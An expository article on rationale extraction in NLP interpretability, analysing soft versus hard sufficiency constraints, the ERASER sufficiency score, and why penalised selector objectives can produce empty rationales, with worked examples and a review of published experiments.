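# Soft and hard sufficiency constraints in rationale selection, and why some rationales come out empty

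## What a rationale is and what it means for one to be sufficient

In machine learning, a rationale is a part of an input, usually a few words of a text, used to explain one prediction. If a classifier labels the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive, the rationale could be "superb", or "acting" and "superb" together. Researchers call such rationales extractive because every word in them comes from the input, unlike a newly written justification.

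Let x be the input, S a set of positions in it, and x_S the words at those positions. "Superb" is the ninth word of the review, so the one-word rationale is S = {9}, and p(positive|x_S) is the probability the model gives the positive label when it receives only that word. The empty set, ∅, selects no words.

A rationale should be sufficient, meaning that the model still predicts the label from the selected words alone, and it should be short. "Plot" and "thin" are in the review too, but a model that received only those two words would probably predict negative. The goals of sufficiency and brevity conflict. A method with a soft constraint penalizes every selected word and accepts weak support for the label if that saves enough words. A method with a hard constraint considers only those sets of words from which the model still predicts the label, and takes the smallest. Under a soft constraint,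 the best-scoring choice is sometimes to select no words at all, which leaves an empty rationale. Whether that is a malfunction or a correct answer depends a good deal on how one defines and tests sufficiency, and papers differ on both.

### Two settings

The idea of learning to extract rationales goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which trains two neural networks together. A selector (the paper's "generator") picks words from the text, and a predictor (its "encoder") predicts the label from those words alone. The selector is trained without labels for which words are right, using a loss with two parts. The first is the squared distance between the predicted rating and the rating in the data. The second is a penalty that grows with the number of selected words and the number of breaks between them, so phrases are penalized less than scattered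 words.

The main test used about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. In one review with five stars for appearance, the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". On about 1,000 reviews with sentence-level annotations, the selector chose 14% of the text as rationales for appearance, and 96% of the chosen words were in sentences about appearance. A baseline that ranked words by attention weights reached 81% when selecting a similar amount of text.

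In the other setting, the task is to explain a model that already exists. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, use no selector. They search over subsets of the context words for the smallest one from which a language model would produce the same next word. In a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty, the words "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" are enough for GPT-2 to predict "constitutionality", and "on Tuesday" is not needed.

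Sufficiency can go wrong in different ways depending on the setting. In joint training, it is a property of two networks that have adapted to each other. With a finished model, it is a property of that model alone, but the model may never have been given an input with most of its words missing.

### Sufficiency, brevity and comprehensiveness

A set S is sufficient for a label y if no other label has a higher probability given x_S, that is, if p(y|x_S) ≥ p(y′|x_S) for every other label y′. Vafa and colleagues impose this condition. Stricter definitions go as far as requiring the label's probability to be the same as on the full input.

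The full input is trivially sufficient for whatever the model predicts from it, so brevity, meaning a small |S|, must be a separate requirement. Brevity is a proxy for readability, as Lei and colleagues assume that people can interpret a short selection.

A rationale is comprehensive if the words left out of it do not support the label by themselves. In "superb acting and a superb script", one "superb" may well be sufficient, but it is not comprehensive, because the other carries the same evidence. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, trace this requirement to work by Mo Yu and colleagues in 2019. They note that optimising for sufficiency and sparsity alone selects only the smallest set of highly indicative words, which leaves out redundant evidence.

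In a real example from Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, a Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks and the human annotator marked one. On scales where 1 is best, that rationale scored 1.0 for sufficiency and 0.001 for comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show more generally that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that choosing between the measures is a substantive decision about what the explanation claims. That seems right, because a smallest sufficient rationale supports the claim that its words were enough, but not that they were all that mattered.

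### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two must be kept separate. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction about reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it would convince the judge of reasoning the model didn't use.

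Human rationales illustrate the gap. Carton and colleagues scored them on six datasets. On five of the six, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four models, than for logistic regression or random forests. In one item, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the next, and annotators marked those two words as the contradiction. A reader would accept that, but the model, given only those words, assigned almost no probability to the contradiction label.

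Sufficiency is evidence of faithfulness, but not proof. A model may predict "positive" from "superb" alone and still have relied on "but the acting" when it processed the whole review. The evidence looks stronger for jointly trained pairs, since the predictor receives only the selected words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) treat such models as faithful by construction in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against accepting such claims without testing them.

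Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, give a concrete reason for the caution. Suppose temperature alone decides whether an ice-cream stand makes any sales. A network needs some value for each unselected feature, usually zero. The selector can then blank out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a zero there means "warm". Predictions stay accurate, but temperature looks unimportant. Since no other feature matters, the rationale on a warm day is empty, even though the predictor infers that the day is warm from the blanked-out temperature.

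### What takes the place of the removed words

That example depends on a choice that every test of sufficiency requires. To run a neural network on "the review minus six words", someone has to decide what the network receives in place of those words. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 explanation methods that rely on removing features and classified them by three choices, one of which is how the features are removed.

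There are three common ways to remove words from a text. The first is to delete them and close the gaps, as Carton and colleagues do. The second is to fill each gap with a neutral token, either a mask token or the padding token, which Brinner and Zarrieß use because the model has learned to ignore it. The third is to fill the gaps with sampled words and average the predictions over many samples. Covert and colleagues argue that removal agrees with the ordinary rules of probability only if one averages over fillings drawn from their distribution given the remaining words. That distribution is hard to model, so Ellinson and colleagues instead draw each feature independently.

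Simple ways of hiding part of an input can distort a model's predictions. Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-2, given only the word "the" at some position other than the first, predicts another "the". They fine-tune the model on contexts with randomly dropped words so that partial inputs resemble its training data. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, then switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible. Placeholders can thus systematically bias predictions towards one class.

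It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared deleting with masking on 14 versions of text classification tasks. The average sufficiency scores had the same sign in 13 of the 14 for BERT and in 12 for Pythia. But these scores were averaged over whole datasets of mostly non-empty human rationales, so they are weak evidence about a single input with everything removed.

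An empty rationale (S = ∅) removes every word from the input. The model then receives an empty sequence, a row of mask tokens, or a stream of sampled texts, depending on the rule for replacing missing words. The label it gives is its default prediction. With sampling from the true distribution of texts, p(y|x_∅) is the model's average probability for y over all texts. If that average is 0.7 for positive, the default prediction is positive. Under deletion or masking, p(y|x_∅) need not equal this average, and the same classifier could default to negative.

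Carton and colleagues found that their model for Wikipedia comments predicts "no attack" from an empty input. An empty rationale therefore counts as almost perfectly sufficient, at 0.971 out of 1, for a harmless comment such as "makes sense. have a good one." They attribute such default predictions to the balance of classes in the data, the model's learned bias terms and the calibration of its probabilities.

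### Which label the rationale has to support

So far y has been "the label", which can mean either the correct label in the data or the model's own prediction on the full input. These differ when the model is wrong. Suppose it classifies the positive film review as negative. It might still predict positive from the word "superb" alone. In that case "superb" is sufficient for the correct label, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted negative on the full review.

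Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human labels, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones and human labels bring in people's views of what the model ought to do. DeYoung and colleagues accordingly score the predicted class, as does *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021). In joint training, however, the predictor still has to learn the task, so Lei and colleagues compare its output with the rating in the data. Kamp and colleagues also use the correct label, because they want to know whether human rationales help a model answer correctly.

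A hard constraint requires a sufficient set. One always exists for the model's own prediction, because the full input is sufficient, but there may be none for the correct label.

### The ERASER score

The most common numerical measure of sufficiency comes from the ERASER benchmark. If j is the class that the model predicts from the full input, the score is

sufficiency = p(j|x) − p(j|x_S),

the drop in probability when only the rationale remains. Low is good. On ERASER's movie reviews, words ranked highest by the explanation method LIME gave an average drop of 0.093, against 0.330 for words in random order.

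The size of a drop in probability does not alone determine whether the label changes. Suppose a two-class model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.52 on the full review and 0.49 on the rationale. The score is an excellent 0.03, but the prediction flips to negative. If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.60, the score is a poor 0.39, but the prediction stays positive. A hard constraint on the label would reject the first rationale and accept the second, even though the first has the better score.

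The score can also be negative. Kamp and colleagues show a film review for which the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone yield a higher probability of positive than the full text does, so the rest of the review evidently lowered that probability. They had expected correct predictions to have low scores, on the theory that a low score marks an informative rationale. On individual inputs, however, correct predictions tended to have higher scores. They propose renaming the measure "contextual impact", since it seems to reflect the effect of the surrounding words.

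But part of that result follows from how they define the score. They score the correct label, and in a two-class task a drop above 0.5 requires the full input to have given that label a probability above 0.5, so the prediction was correct. Likewise, a score below −0.5 guarantees a wrong prediction. These are the thresholds they report for BERT on one two-class task, detecting arguments on unfamiliar topics. If they had scored the predicted class, as ERASER does, readers could not have told from the score whether the prediction was correct.

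The ERASER score of an empty rationale is p(j|x) − p(j|x_∅), which can be small. Suppose the model gives the predicted label a probability of 0.90 on the full input and 0.80 on the empty input. The empty rationale then scores 0.10. A one-word rationale that scores 0.05 recovers only half of that drop, even though its score looks nearly perfect. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale the measure so that the empty rationale scores 0 and a rationale with no drop scores 1, which gives the one-word rationale 0.5. On the Wikipedia comments, human rationales for "no attack" looked highly sufficient before the rescaling but barely more informative than an empty rationale after it.

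## Why a penalised objective can select no words

The comparison with an empty input also matters when a method chooses the rationale. Under a soft constraint, a set of words is worth selecting only if it raises the label's probability above its value for an empty input by enough to offset a penalty of λ per word. If no set does, the best choice is the empty set, ∅, even if the model then predicts a different label.

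### The objective and its best selector

Lei and colleagues add their penalty to a squared error because their labels are ratings. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, restate the objective for classification, where the error becomes −log p(y|x_S). This error is 0 when the model gives the label a probability of 1, 0.105 at 0.9, 0.693 at 0.5 and 2.303 at 0.1. They keep both original penalties, one on selected words and one on switches between selected and unselected words. They point out that without these penalties, nothing would stop the selector from choosing the whole input.

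Vafa and colleagues leave out the penalty on switches. In their version, training maximises

E[log p(y|x_S) − λ|S|].

The expectation E is an average over the inputs and labels in the data and over the selector's random choices. The selector is a probability distribution q(S|x,y) over sets of positions. For "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", it might select only "superb" 80% of the time and both "acting" and "superb" the other 20%.

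Such randomness never improves the objective, as they prove in an appendix. The score of one set S is g(x,y,S) = log p(y|x_S) − λ|S|. For a given input and label, a selector's expected score is a weighted average of g over all sets, so it cannot exceed the score from always picking the set with the largest g. For example, if "superb" scores −0.6 and the two-word set scores −1.1, the 80/20 mixture averages −0.7, which is worse than always choosing "superb". Some deterministic selector is therefore always optimal, though choosing randomly among sets tied for the best score does equally well.

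The proof holds for any predictor. It lets one treat each input separately and, after a change of sign, look for the set that minimises

λ|S| − log p(y|x_S).

This quantity is the cost of S.

The proof assumes that the selector is given the label, but in many systems it is given only the input. It must then choose one set of words for all the labels the input might have, so it minimises the average of the penalised objective over those labels. Randomness doesn't help this selector either, by the same argument. The two cases are the same if the input determines the label, as it always does when y is the model's own prediction.

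A more important limit is that the result describes the optimum, which training may not find. A text of n words has 2^n possible selections, so Lei and colleagues estimate the expected value of the objective from a few sampled selections. A trained selector may return ∅ when another set has a lower value, or return words when ∅ has a lower value. Empty rationales in an experiment could thus come from the objective or from a failure to optimise it.

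### When no words cost least

Vafa and colleagues do not say how large λ must be before ∅ wins, but the condition follows directly from the cost. The empty set has no words to pay for, so it costs −log p(y|x_∅). It costs no more than a non-empty set S if

−log p(y|x_∅) ≤ λ|S| − log p(y|x_S).

Rearranging gives

λ ≥ [log p(y|x_S) − log p(y|x_∅)] / |S|.

The right-hand side is the gain per word, which is how much S raises the log probability of the label above its default value, divided by the number of words in S. The empty set ∅ is optimal when λ is at least the highest gain per word of any non-empty set. If λ equals that value, ∅ ties with another set.

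Finding the highest gain per word may require a search over all subsets, but a simple upper bound needs no search. Since log p(y|x_S) is at most 0 and S has at least one word, no gain per word can exceed −log p(y|x_∅). A penalty of λ ≥ −log p(y|x_∅) therefore makes ∅ optimal, whatever the input contains. If the default is an even split between two labels, this threshold is log 2, or 0.693. With four equally likely labels, it is 1.386. If the model already gives the label a probability of 0.9 by default, a penalty of only 0.105 is enough.

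The second bound comes from taking S to be the full input. If the input has n words and λ is below [log p(y|x) − log p(y|x_∅)]/n, selecting every word gives a lower objective value than selecting none, so ∅ cannot be optimal. Suppose the model gives the nine-word film review a probability of 0.95 for positive on the full text and 0.40 on the empty input. Then ∅ cannot be optimal when λ is below 0.096, and it must be optimal when λ is 0.916 or above. Between those values, whether ∅ is optimal depends on how well smaller sets of words predict the label.

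The same reasoning limits the length of any optimal rationale. Its objective value can be no higher than that of ∅, so |S| is at most −log p(y|x_∅)/λ. If the model gives each of two labels probability 0.5 when no words are selected, then with λ = 0.1 an optimal rationale has at most six words, even if the model needs seven or more to recognise the label.

### An example with two labels

A model might label a review positive because of a phrase like "not bad", in which neither word alone is good evidence. In this made-up example, which does not come from Vafa and colleagues, the probability of positive is 0.40 with no words, 0.45 with the best single word and 0.95 with the best pair. The penalised objective then has the following values at four penalty weights.

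| Price λ | No words | Best single word | Best pair | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.251 | pair |
| 0.4 | 0.916 | 1.199 | 0.851 | pair |
| 0.4325 | 0.916 | 1.231 | 0.916 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.916 | 1.299 | 1.051 | no words |

At λ = 0.5, the empty rationale ∅ minimises the objective. Given no words, the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to positive and 0.60 to negative, so it does not predict the label being explained. A sufficient pair of words exists, but its length penalty is too large for it to be selected. Longer rationales do not change this result, because the objective would be at least 1.5 for three words even if they made the model certain.

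The gain per word explains where the switch happens. The best single word gains log(0.45/0.40) = 0.118. The pair gains log(0.95/0.40) = 0.865 in total, or 0.4325 per word. The pair is optimal when the penalty per word is just below 0.4325, and ∅ is optimal above that. The single word is never optimal, because it beats ∅ only at penalties below 0.118, where the pair has a much better objective value. So as the penalty rises, the rationale goes directly from two words to none.

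A set of k words scores better than ∅ only if it multiplies the label's probability by more than e^(λk). At λ = 0.5, that factor is 1.65 for one word and 2.72 for two. The label's probability under ∅ is 0.40, so two words would have to raise it above 1.09. Since a probability can't exceed 1, no two-word rationale for this label can score better than ∅ at this λ.

The evidence in a text is often redundant, so most of the gain comes early, as it does with the second word in this example. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, illustrate this with the comment "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half shows that the comment is positive, so adding the other barely reduces the error. They also tested a trained predictor on beer reviews, varying the share of the true rationale in its input, and found that the later parts contributed little. They consider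 this a problem because training then does little to make the model find the rest of the rationale.

Redundancy, however, protects against empty rationales. If the middle probability in the example rises from 0.45 to 0.90 and the others stay the same, the best single word gains 0.811 and the second word adds only 0.054. At any penalty per word between those two values, the optimum is one word, and that word is sufficient. A penalty of 0.5, which removed the whole rationale for "not bad", now removes only a redundant word.

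### High and low prices in practice

Whether a value of λ is high or low depends on the size of the error term. Lei and colleagues tried penalties of 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004 per word and chose among them so that rationales would be neither too long nor too short. If the error were measured in log probabilities, 0.0003 would be negligible. With two labels that are equally likely when no words are selected, a rationale could contain more than 2,000 words before its penalty exceeded the error of an empty one. But Lei and colleagues scaled the ratings to lie between 0 and 1, and a network that read the full text had a squared error of only about 0.009. Their rationales for appearance came to about 20 words in a review of average length. At 0.0003 each, those words add 0.006 to the objective, which is not much less than the full-text network's error.

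With squared error, the reviews most likely to get an empty rationale are those with a rating close to the default prediction. Lei and colleagues set the penalty for each switch at twice the penalty for each word. Any nonempty selection short of the whole text has at least one word and one switch, so with a word penalty of 0.0003, its total penalty is at least 0.0009. Selecting the whole of an average review incurs a penalty of about 0.043. If the default prediction is within 0.03 of the true rating, or 0.15 stars on the original five-star scale, its squared error is below 0.0009 and ∅ is optimal. This can happen even when the review gives clear reasons for its middling rating, because selecting those words would remove almost no error.

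*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) is at the opposite extreme, with a very small size penalty for text. Bassan, Eliav and Gur train one network to give both a prediction and a rationale. Their loss includes −log p(y|x_S), where y is the network's own prediction on the full input, and a penalty for the size of the rationale. They note that an empty set gets the best possible score for size but is generally unfaithful. For text, they selected a penalty weight of 0.000001 when they replaced missing words with mask tokens and 0.0000001 when they sampled replacements. Even at the higher weight, 500 words would add only 0.0005 to the loss.

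Length penalties this small cannot make ∅ optimal unless the words add almost nothing to the default. Instead, they produce long rationales. With mask tokens, the network selected 29% of the words in film reviews and 39% in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and these selections preserved the prediction in 98% and 96% of cases. With sampled replacements, it selected about half the words in both tasks. In a separate test on images of digits, Bassan and colleagues found that the selected share approached 50% as the penalty approached zero. They attribute this to the network's random initial state, which a negligible penalty leaves almost unchanged. The 50% figures for text may have the same cause, in which case those lengths are weak evidence of how many words the predictions needed.

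### From a soft constraint to an empty rationale

Vafa and colleagues observe that the penalised objective does not require the true label to be the most probable one given x_S, and that in practice this soft constraint sometimes leads to empty rationales. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The best selector minimises λ|S| − log p(y|x_S) for each input.
2. Nothing in this cost requires y to be the most probable label given x_S.
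3. The best set may therefore be insufficient.
4. The best set may therefore be empty.

The argument establishes insufficiency, subject to the qualification about selectors that do not see the label, but an insufficient rationale need not be empty. Suppose the label's probability is 0.10 with no words, 0.40 with the best single word and 0.45 with the best pair. At λ = 0.5, the penalised objective is 2.303, 1.416 and 1.799 respectively, and it is at least 1.5 for three or more words. The optimum is therefore a single word, which is insufficient because a two-label model still predicts the other label from it.

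An empty optimum can also be sufficient. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.70 when no words are selected. The penalised objective is then 0.357 for ∅. At λ = 0.5 it is higher for every other set, so ∅ is the optimum, and the model still predicts the correct label from it.

A soft constraint allows a rationale that fails to support the label, but the rationale will be empty only if the penalty per word is at least as high as the best gain per word. In the "not bad" example, the constraint is equally soft at penalties of 0.4 and 0.5, but the rationale is empty only at 0.5. A hard constraint would rule out ∅ at either penalty, since the default prediction in that example is negative.

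Vafa and colleagues cite evidence for empty rationales that comes from a somewhat different objective. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained a version of Lei and colleagues' model that penalises words only beyond a target share of the text. The condition on λ therefore cannot explain why a selector would choose no words.

Jain and colleagues' penalty on switches might favour an empty selection, which has no switches, over a phrase in the middle of a text, which has two. They divide the number of switches by the number of gaps between words and multiply the result by a weight of up to 2. In a 17-word sentence, the penalty for a phrase can then be 0.25, which is more than the phrase gains by raising the label's probability from 0.50 to 0.60. In a 300-word document, the penalty for the same phrase is only 0.013. They also tried a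 weight of zero, at which neither penalty favours an empty selection over a short rationale. Their empty rationales are therefore weak evidence that a penalty per word was too high, and difficulties in training are at least as plausible a cause.

### A guarantee that the optimum is sufficient

A soft constraint can also lead to a provably sufficient rationale. If any set S has λ|S| − log p(y|x_S) below log 2, the optimal set is sufficient. This guarantee is not in Vafa and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their cost function alone.

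To prove this, let S* be the optimal set. Its objective value is no higher than that of S, so it is also below log 2. The word penalty λ|S*| cannot be negative, so −log p(y|x_S*) must be below log 2 too, which means that p(y|x_S*) is greater than 1/2. The probabilities of all the other labels then add up to less than 1/2, so y is the most probable label given S*, and S* is sufficient.

Applying this guarantee doesn't require knowing the optimum, because finding any set with an objective value below log 2 is enough. A set that gives the label a probability p above 1/2 meets this condition when the penalty per word is below log(2p)/|S|. In the "not bad" example, the pair has p = 0.95, so the guarantee applies when the penalty per word is below 0.321. Between 0.321 and 0.4325, the pair is still optimal and sufficient, but no set has an objective value below log 2. So when the guarantee doesn't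 apply, the optimum may or may not be sufficient.

The guarantee doesn't rule out an empty rationale either. With a default probability of 0.70, the objective at ∅ is below log 2, and ∅ may be the optimum. If the default prediction is a different label, however, ∅ is insufficient, and the guarantee ensures that the optimum contains at least one word.

The guarantee is most useful with two labels. With many labels, the most probable one often has a probability below one half, so there may be no set of words that brings the objective below log 2, even with no penalty for the number of words. In an illustration by Vafa and colleagues, the words "loud" and "dogs" give "bark" a probability of 0.41 as the last word of a sentence. "Bark" could easily be the most probable word in a vocabulary of thousands, but −log 0.41 is 0.892, which is above log 2 even before adding the penalty for the two words.

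### One price for every input

Methods with a soft constraint normally use the same λ for a whole dataset. Bastings and colleagues call the penalty weights in the earlier model "fixed hyperparameters", meaning researchers set them before training and the selector cannot adjust them for a difficult text. Yet Lei and colleagues themselves expect rationales to vary substantially between instances.

A fixed penalty per word is most likely to produce an empty rationale when the evidence is spread over many words. Suppose that in several reviews the label's probability is 0.40 with no words selected and can rise to 0.95, but the number of words needed to reach 0.95 differs. Suppose also that these words either contribute equally to the gain in log probability or contribute nothing until all of them are selected. The total gain is 0.865 in every review. If one word provides all of it, the objective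 selects that word at any penalty below 0.865. If five words are needed, the penalty must be below 0.173, and if 20 are needed, it must be below 0.043. At λ = 0.1, the objective selects all eight words in a review that needs eight but none in a review that needs nine, even though the model may be equally confident about both when given the full text.

This pattern is awkward for an explanation method, because readers need more help with a label that depends on many small clues than with one that depends on a single decisive word, which they can often spot themselves. Lowering λ enough keeps the 20-word rationale, but it also lets redundant words into other rationales. In the redundant version of the example, the second word raised the probability only from 0.90 to 0.95, yet it becomes worth selecting once the per-word penalty falls below 0.054.

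There is a reasonable argument for using the same penalty λ for every word, because the optimal selections then have the lowest total error over the dataset for the total number of words selected. If other selections had the same number of words and a lower total error, they would also have a lower penalised objective, so the original selections would not have been optimal. Someone who wants to compress a large collection of texts while keeping the labels predictable should therefore use the same penalty for every word. But a person asking why the model labelled one particular review as positive isn't helped by leaving out words from that review to keep more in others.

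Differences in default probability make the penalty's effect on reviews even more uneven. Suppose that with no words selected, the model gives negative a probability of 0.60 and positive 0.40, and that a negative review and a positive review each need a pair of words to reach 0.95 for their own label. The gain per word is 0.230 for the negative review and 0.4325 for the positive one. At λ = 0.3, the negative review gets an empty rationale and the positive review keeps its two words. The empty rationale is sufficient because the model predicts negative by default. At λ = 0.5, both rationales are empty, and only the negative review's is sufficient.

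Researchers often use the average length of the rationales to choose λ, but this average can look sensible even when some rationales are empty. If one of two 100-word reviews gets a 20-word rationale and the other gets none, the average is 10% of the review.

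## What experiments have reported about empty rationales

The paper that Vafa and colleagues cite for empty rationales, by Jain and colleagues, is mainly about FRESH, its proposed method for training the selector and the predictor separately. It compares FRESH with two jointly trained models and mentions empty rationales in two sentences about those models, one in the main text and one in an appendix.

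### What Jain and colleagues observed

Jain and colleagues rebuilt the two jointly trained models, one by Lei and colleagues and the other by Bastings and colleagues, around BERT and similar pre-trained language models. They used five datasets: single sentences from film reviews (17 words on average), news items (30), reading passages with a question and a proposed answer (297), abstracts of medical trials (349) and full film reviews (728). The target length was 10% to 30% of the text, depending on the dataset. For the Lei model, they tried 20 random settings of the penalty weights, kept the one with the best F1 score on development data, and measured the spread over five random seeds. They did not run this search for the Bastings model, which adjusts its own penalty weight during training.

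In the experiments, both models tended to "predict either complete or empty text as rationale". The appendix plots the average rationale length for each setting of the Lei model on three of the datasets. According to the appendix, the search often missed the desired length because the selector chose either the entire document or no tokens.

This is weak support for a claim about soft constraints. "Many" covers complete and empty selections together, and the paper gives no rate for either. An average length of zero also means that the rationale was empty for every text in the dataset, whereas a per-word penalty that is somewhat too high would usually empty only the rationales of texts whose evidence is weak or scattered.

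The paper's main results do not fill the gap, because Jain and colleagues restricted every rationale to the target length k at test time to make the comparison with FRESH fair. They report one score for k adjacent words and another for the top k words, which suggests that they ranked words by the selector's scores. If so, even a text with an empty selection received k words, and the published scores do not measure how the predictor performed with no words.

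The scores show how unstable the training was. They are macro F1 scores, the average of the F1 scores for each label, with a maximum of 1. With k adjacent words, the Lei model scored between 0.49 and 0.83 on film-review sentences depending on the seed, while the attention-based version of FRESH stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. On news items, the Bastings model ranged from 0.18 to 0.78. The paper gives 0.77 as the mean of those runs, which can't be right if there were five, because one score of 0.18 and four scores of 0.78 would average only 0.66. The 0.77 may be the median, in which case most runs worked and at least one failed badly. A model that gave every news item the same label would score 0.10, so the worst run had learned very little.

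### Whether a price per word explains the collapse

For the Lei model, Jain and colleagues added this penalty to the prediction error:

a · max(0, |S|/n − d) + b · (number of switches)/(n − 1).

Here n is the number of words in the text and d is the target share. They drew a between 0.01 and 1 on a logarithmic scale, and b from 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. Only the switch term can favour an empty rationale over a short phrase, and it favours the whole text just as much, because neither the empty rationale nor the whole text contains a switch.

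The full text usually does best in that comparison. In a made-up 17-word sentence with a target of 20%, the label's probability is 0.50 with no words, 0.80 with a three-word phrase from the middle and 0.95 with the full text. With b at 2, the phrase incurs a penalty of 0.25 for its switches and none for its length. The totals, including the prediction error, are as follows.

| Length weight a | No words | Three-word phrase | Whole sentence | Lowest |
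|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.473 | 0.059 | whole sentence |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.473 | 0.131 | whole sentence |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.473 | 0.851 | phrase |

Selecting nothing is never the best choice here, but it can be if the phrase is weaker. If the phrase's probability is 0.60, its total is 0.761, which is worse than the empty selection's. Selecting the whole sentence is still better than either unless a is above 0.80, which happens in about one draw in twenty. At the lower values of b, even this weak phrase is better than the empty selection, and in long documents the switches add almost nothing to the total.

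So the penalties could explain why some runs selected the complete text, at least on short texts, but they rarely make an empty selection optimal. That calculation assumes a predictor that can already use the words it receives, whereas a jointly trained predictor has to learn to do so from whatever the selector passes on. If the selector happens to pick almost nothing early in training, the predictor learns little beyond how common each label is, and gives a probability of 0.50 whatever words it receives. Every selection then has an error of 0.693, the phrase still has a penalty of 0.25 for its switches, and the empty selection has the lowest total. Training therefore doesn't push the selector to add words, and without those words the predictor can't learn to use them. A selector that starts by taking everything can get stuck in the same way, because a predictor trained on full texts does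 worse on fragments. Either extreme can persist even when a short phrase would be better for the selector and predictor together.

Noise in training makes it easier to fall into such a trap. The Lei model learns by REINFORCE, which samples a few selections, computes the loss of each and makes the better ones more likely. Jain and colleagues blame this procedure for high variance and for sensitivity to the penalty weights. REINFORCE can't be the whole explanation, because they saw the same collapse in the Bastings model, which doesn't use it. That model's selector instead draws a number between 0 and 1 for each word, with exact zeros and ones possible, in a way that lets ordinary gradients pass through the choice.

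A high penalty per word is an even poorer explanation for empty rationales in the Bastings model. Its objective includes the term λ(R − r), where R is the expected amount of selected text and r is the target. Training raises λ while the model selects too much and lowers it while the model selects too little. As Bastings and colleagues write the objective, λ can become negative, and selecting a word then reduces the loss. The incentive to select words should therefore grow for as long as the model selects nothing.

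The two collapsing models both used joint training and BERT. Jain and colleagues, who trained only the top two layers, suspect that replacing the vectors of unselected words with zeros harms transformers, especially when most layers stay fixed. With simpler recurrent networks, Bastings and colleagues had hit their targets exactly, at 13% of the text for a beer's appearance and 7% for its smell and its feel in the mouth. But BERT can't explain every failure, because Bastings and colleagues also tried the self-adjusting λ on their copy of the Lei model, without BERT, and report instabilities such as the selection of all words.

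The reported 13% and 7% are averages, so individual rationales could still be empty. Rationales can also be empty because the training target applies to the expected amount of selected text, while at test time the model takes the most likely option for each word. If every word in a review has a 0.8 probability of being left out, the expected selection is 20% of the review, which can meet the target in training, but the rationale at test time is empty.

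### Signs of empty rationales in other experiments

*ERASER*'s results for the Lei model look like another case of collapse. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) says DeYoung and colleagues noted "rationale collapse" in this model. *Why do you think that?* (2020) reprints the scores of a version trained without human rationales. That version scored 0.0 out of 100 for overlap with the human rationales on the reading passages and on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against documents.

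A score that low is hard to reach without selecting almost nothing. Human rationales cover about 18% of a reading passage, so selecting the full text would give an overlap score of around 30, and words picked at random would also hit some of the marked ones. A selector that always chose a token no annotator marks would also score zero, so the score strongly suggests empty rationales but doesn't measure how many there are.

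The same model's F1 for the labels was 64.8 on the passages and 71.8 on FEVER. Those scores may not depend on the documents. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the selector chooses only from the passage, but the predictor also receives the question and the proposed answer. The predictor therefore still has text to read when the rationale is empty, and its default prediction can differ between questions. In such a task, an empty rationale can be sufficient because the predictor can infer the answer from the question.

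One report does fit the account in which the penalty for selecting words outweighs their benefit to the prediction. INVASE is a jointly trained method that penalises every selected feature, starting with the first. *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) applied it to classifiers trained under differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the people in the training data. At two strict privacy settings, INVASE "selected no features as important". A classifier trained with that much noise may depend only weakly on any feature, which would make selecting none reasonable. But the result averages selection probabilities over the test data, so it does not show how many individual selections were empty.

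### Selecting nothing as a signal

An empty selection can also carry information about the label. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a failure they call degeneration, in which the selector encodes the label in trivial features of the rationale such as punctuation or position. In their example, the selector picks the first word of a text when the label is 0 and the last word when it is 1. The predictor learns to check which end the word came from. It is always right, and the rationale is one word long, but the word explains nothing. (Jain and colleagues also write that their models "degenerate", but they mean the collapse to complete or empty text.)

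The example is only slightly simpler than what happens in practice. The selector in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) degenerated in most cases, eventually choosing the first sentence for one class and any sentence but the first for the other. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes the general problem as a predictor powerful enough to recognise any trivial pattern that separates rationales with opposite labels.

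An empty rationale can itself signal the label. If a selector picks nothing for negative reviews and the word "the" for positive ones, the predictor can learn this code, and both rationales are then sufficient. A hard constraint would not help, because the predictor gives the negative label the highest probability when it receives no words, so the empty set satisfies the constraint and no set is smaller. Yu and colleagues warn that giving the selector the label makes degeneration worse, because the selector then only has to pass it on. The objective that Vafa and colleagues analyse does give the selector the label.

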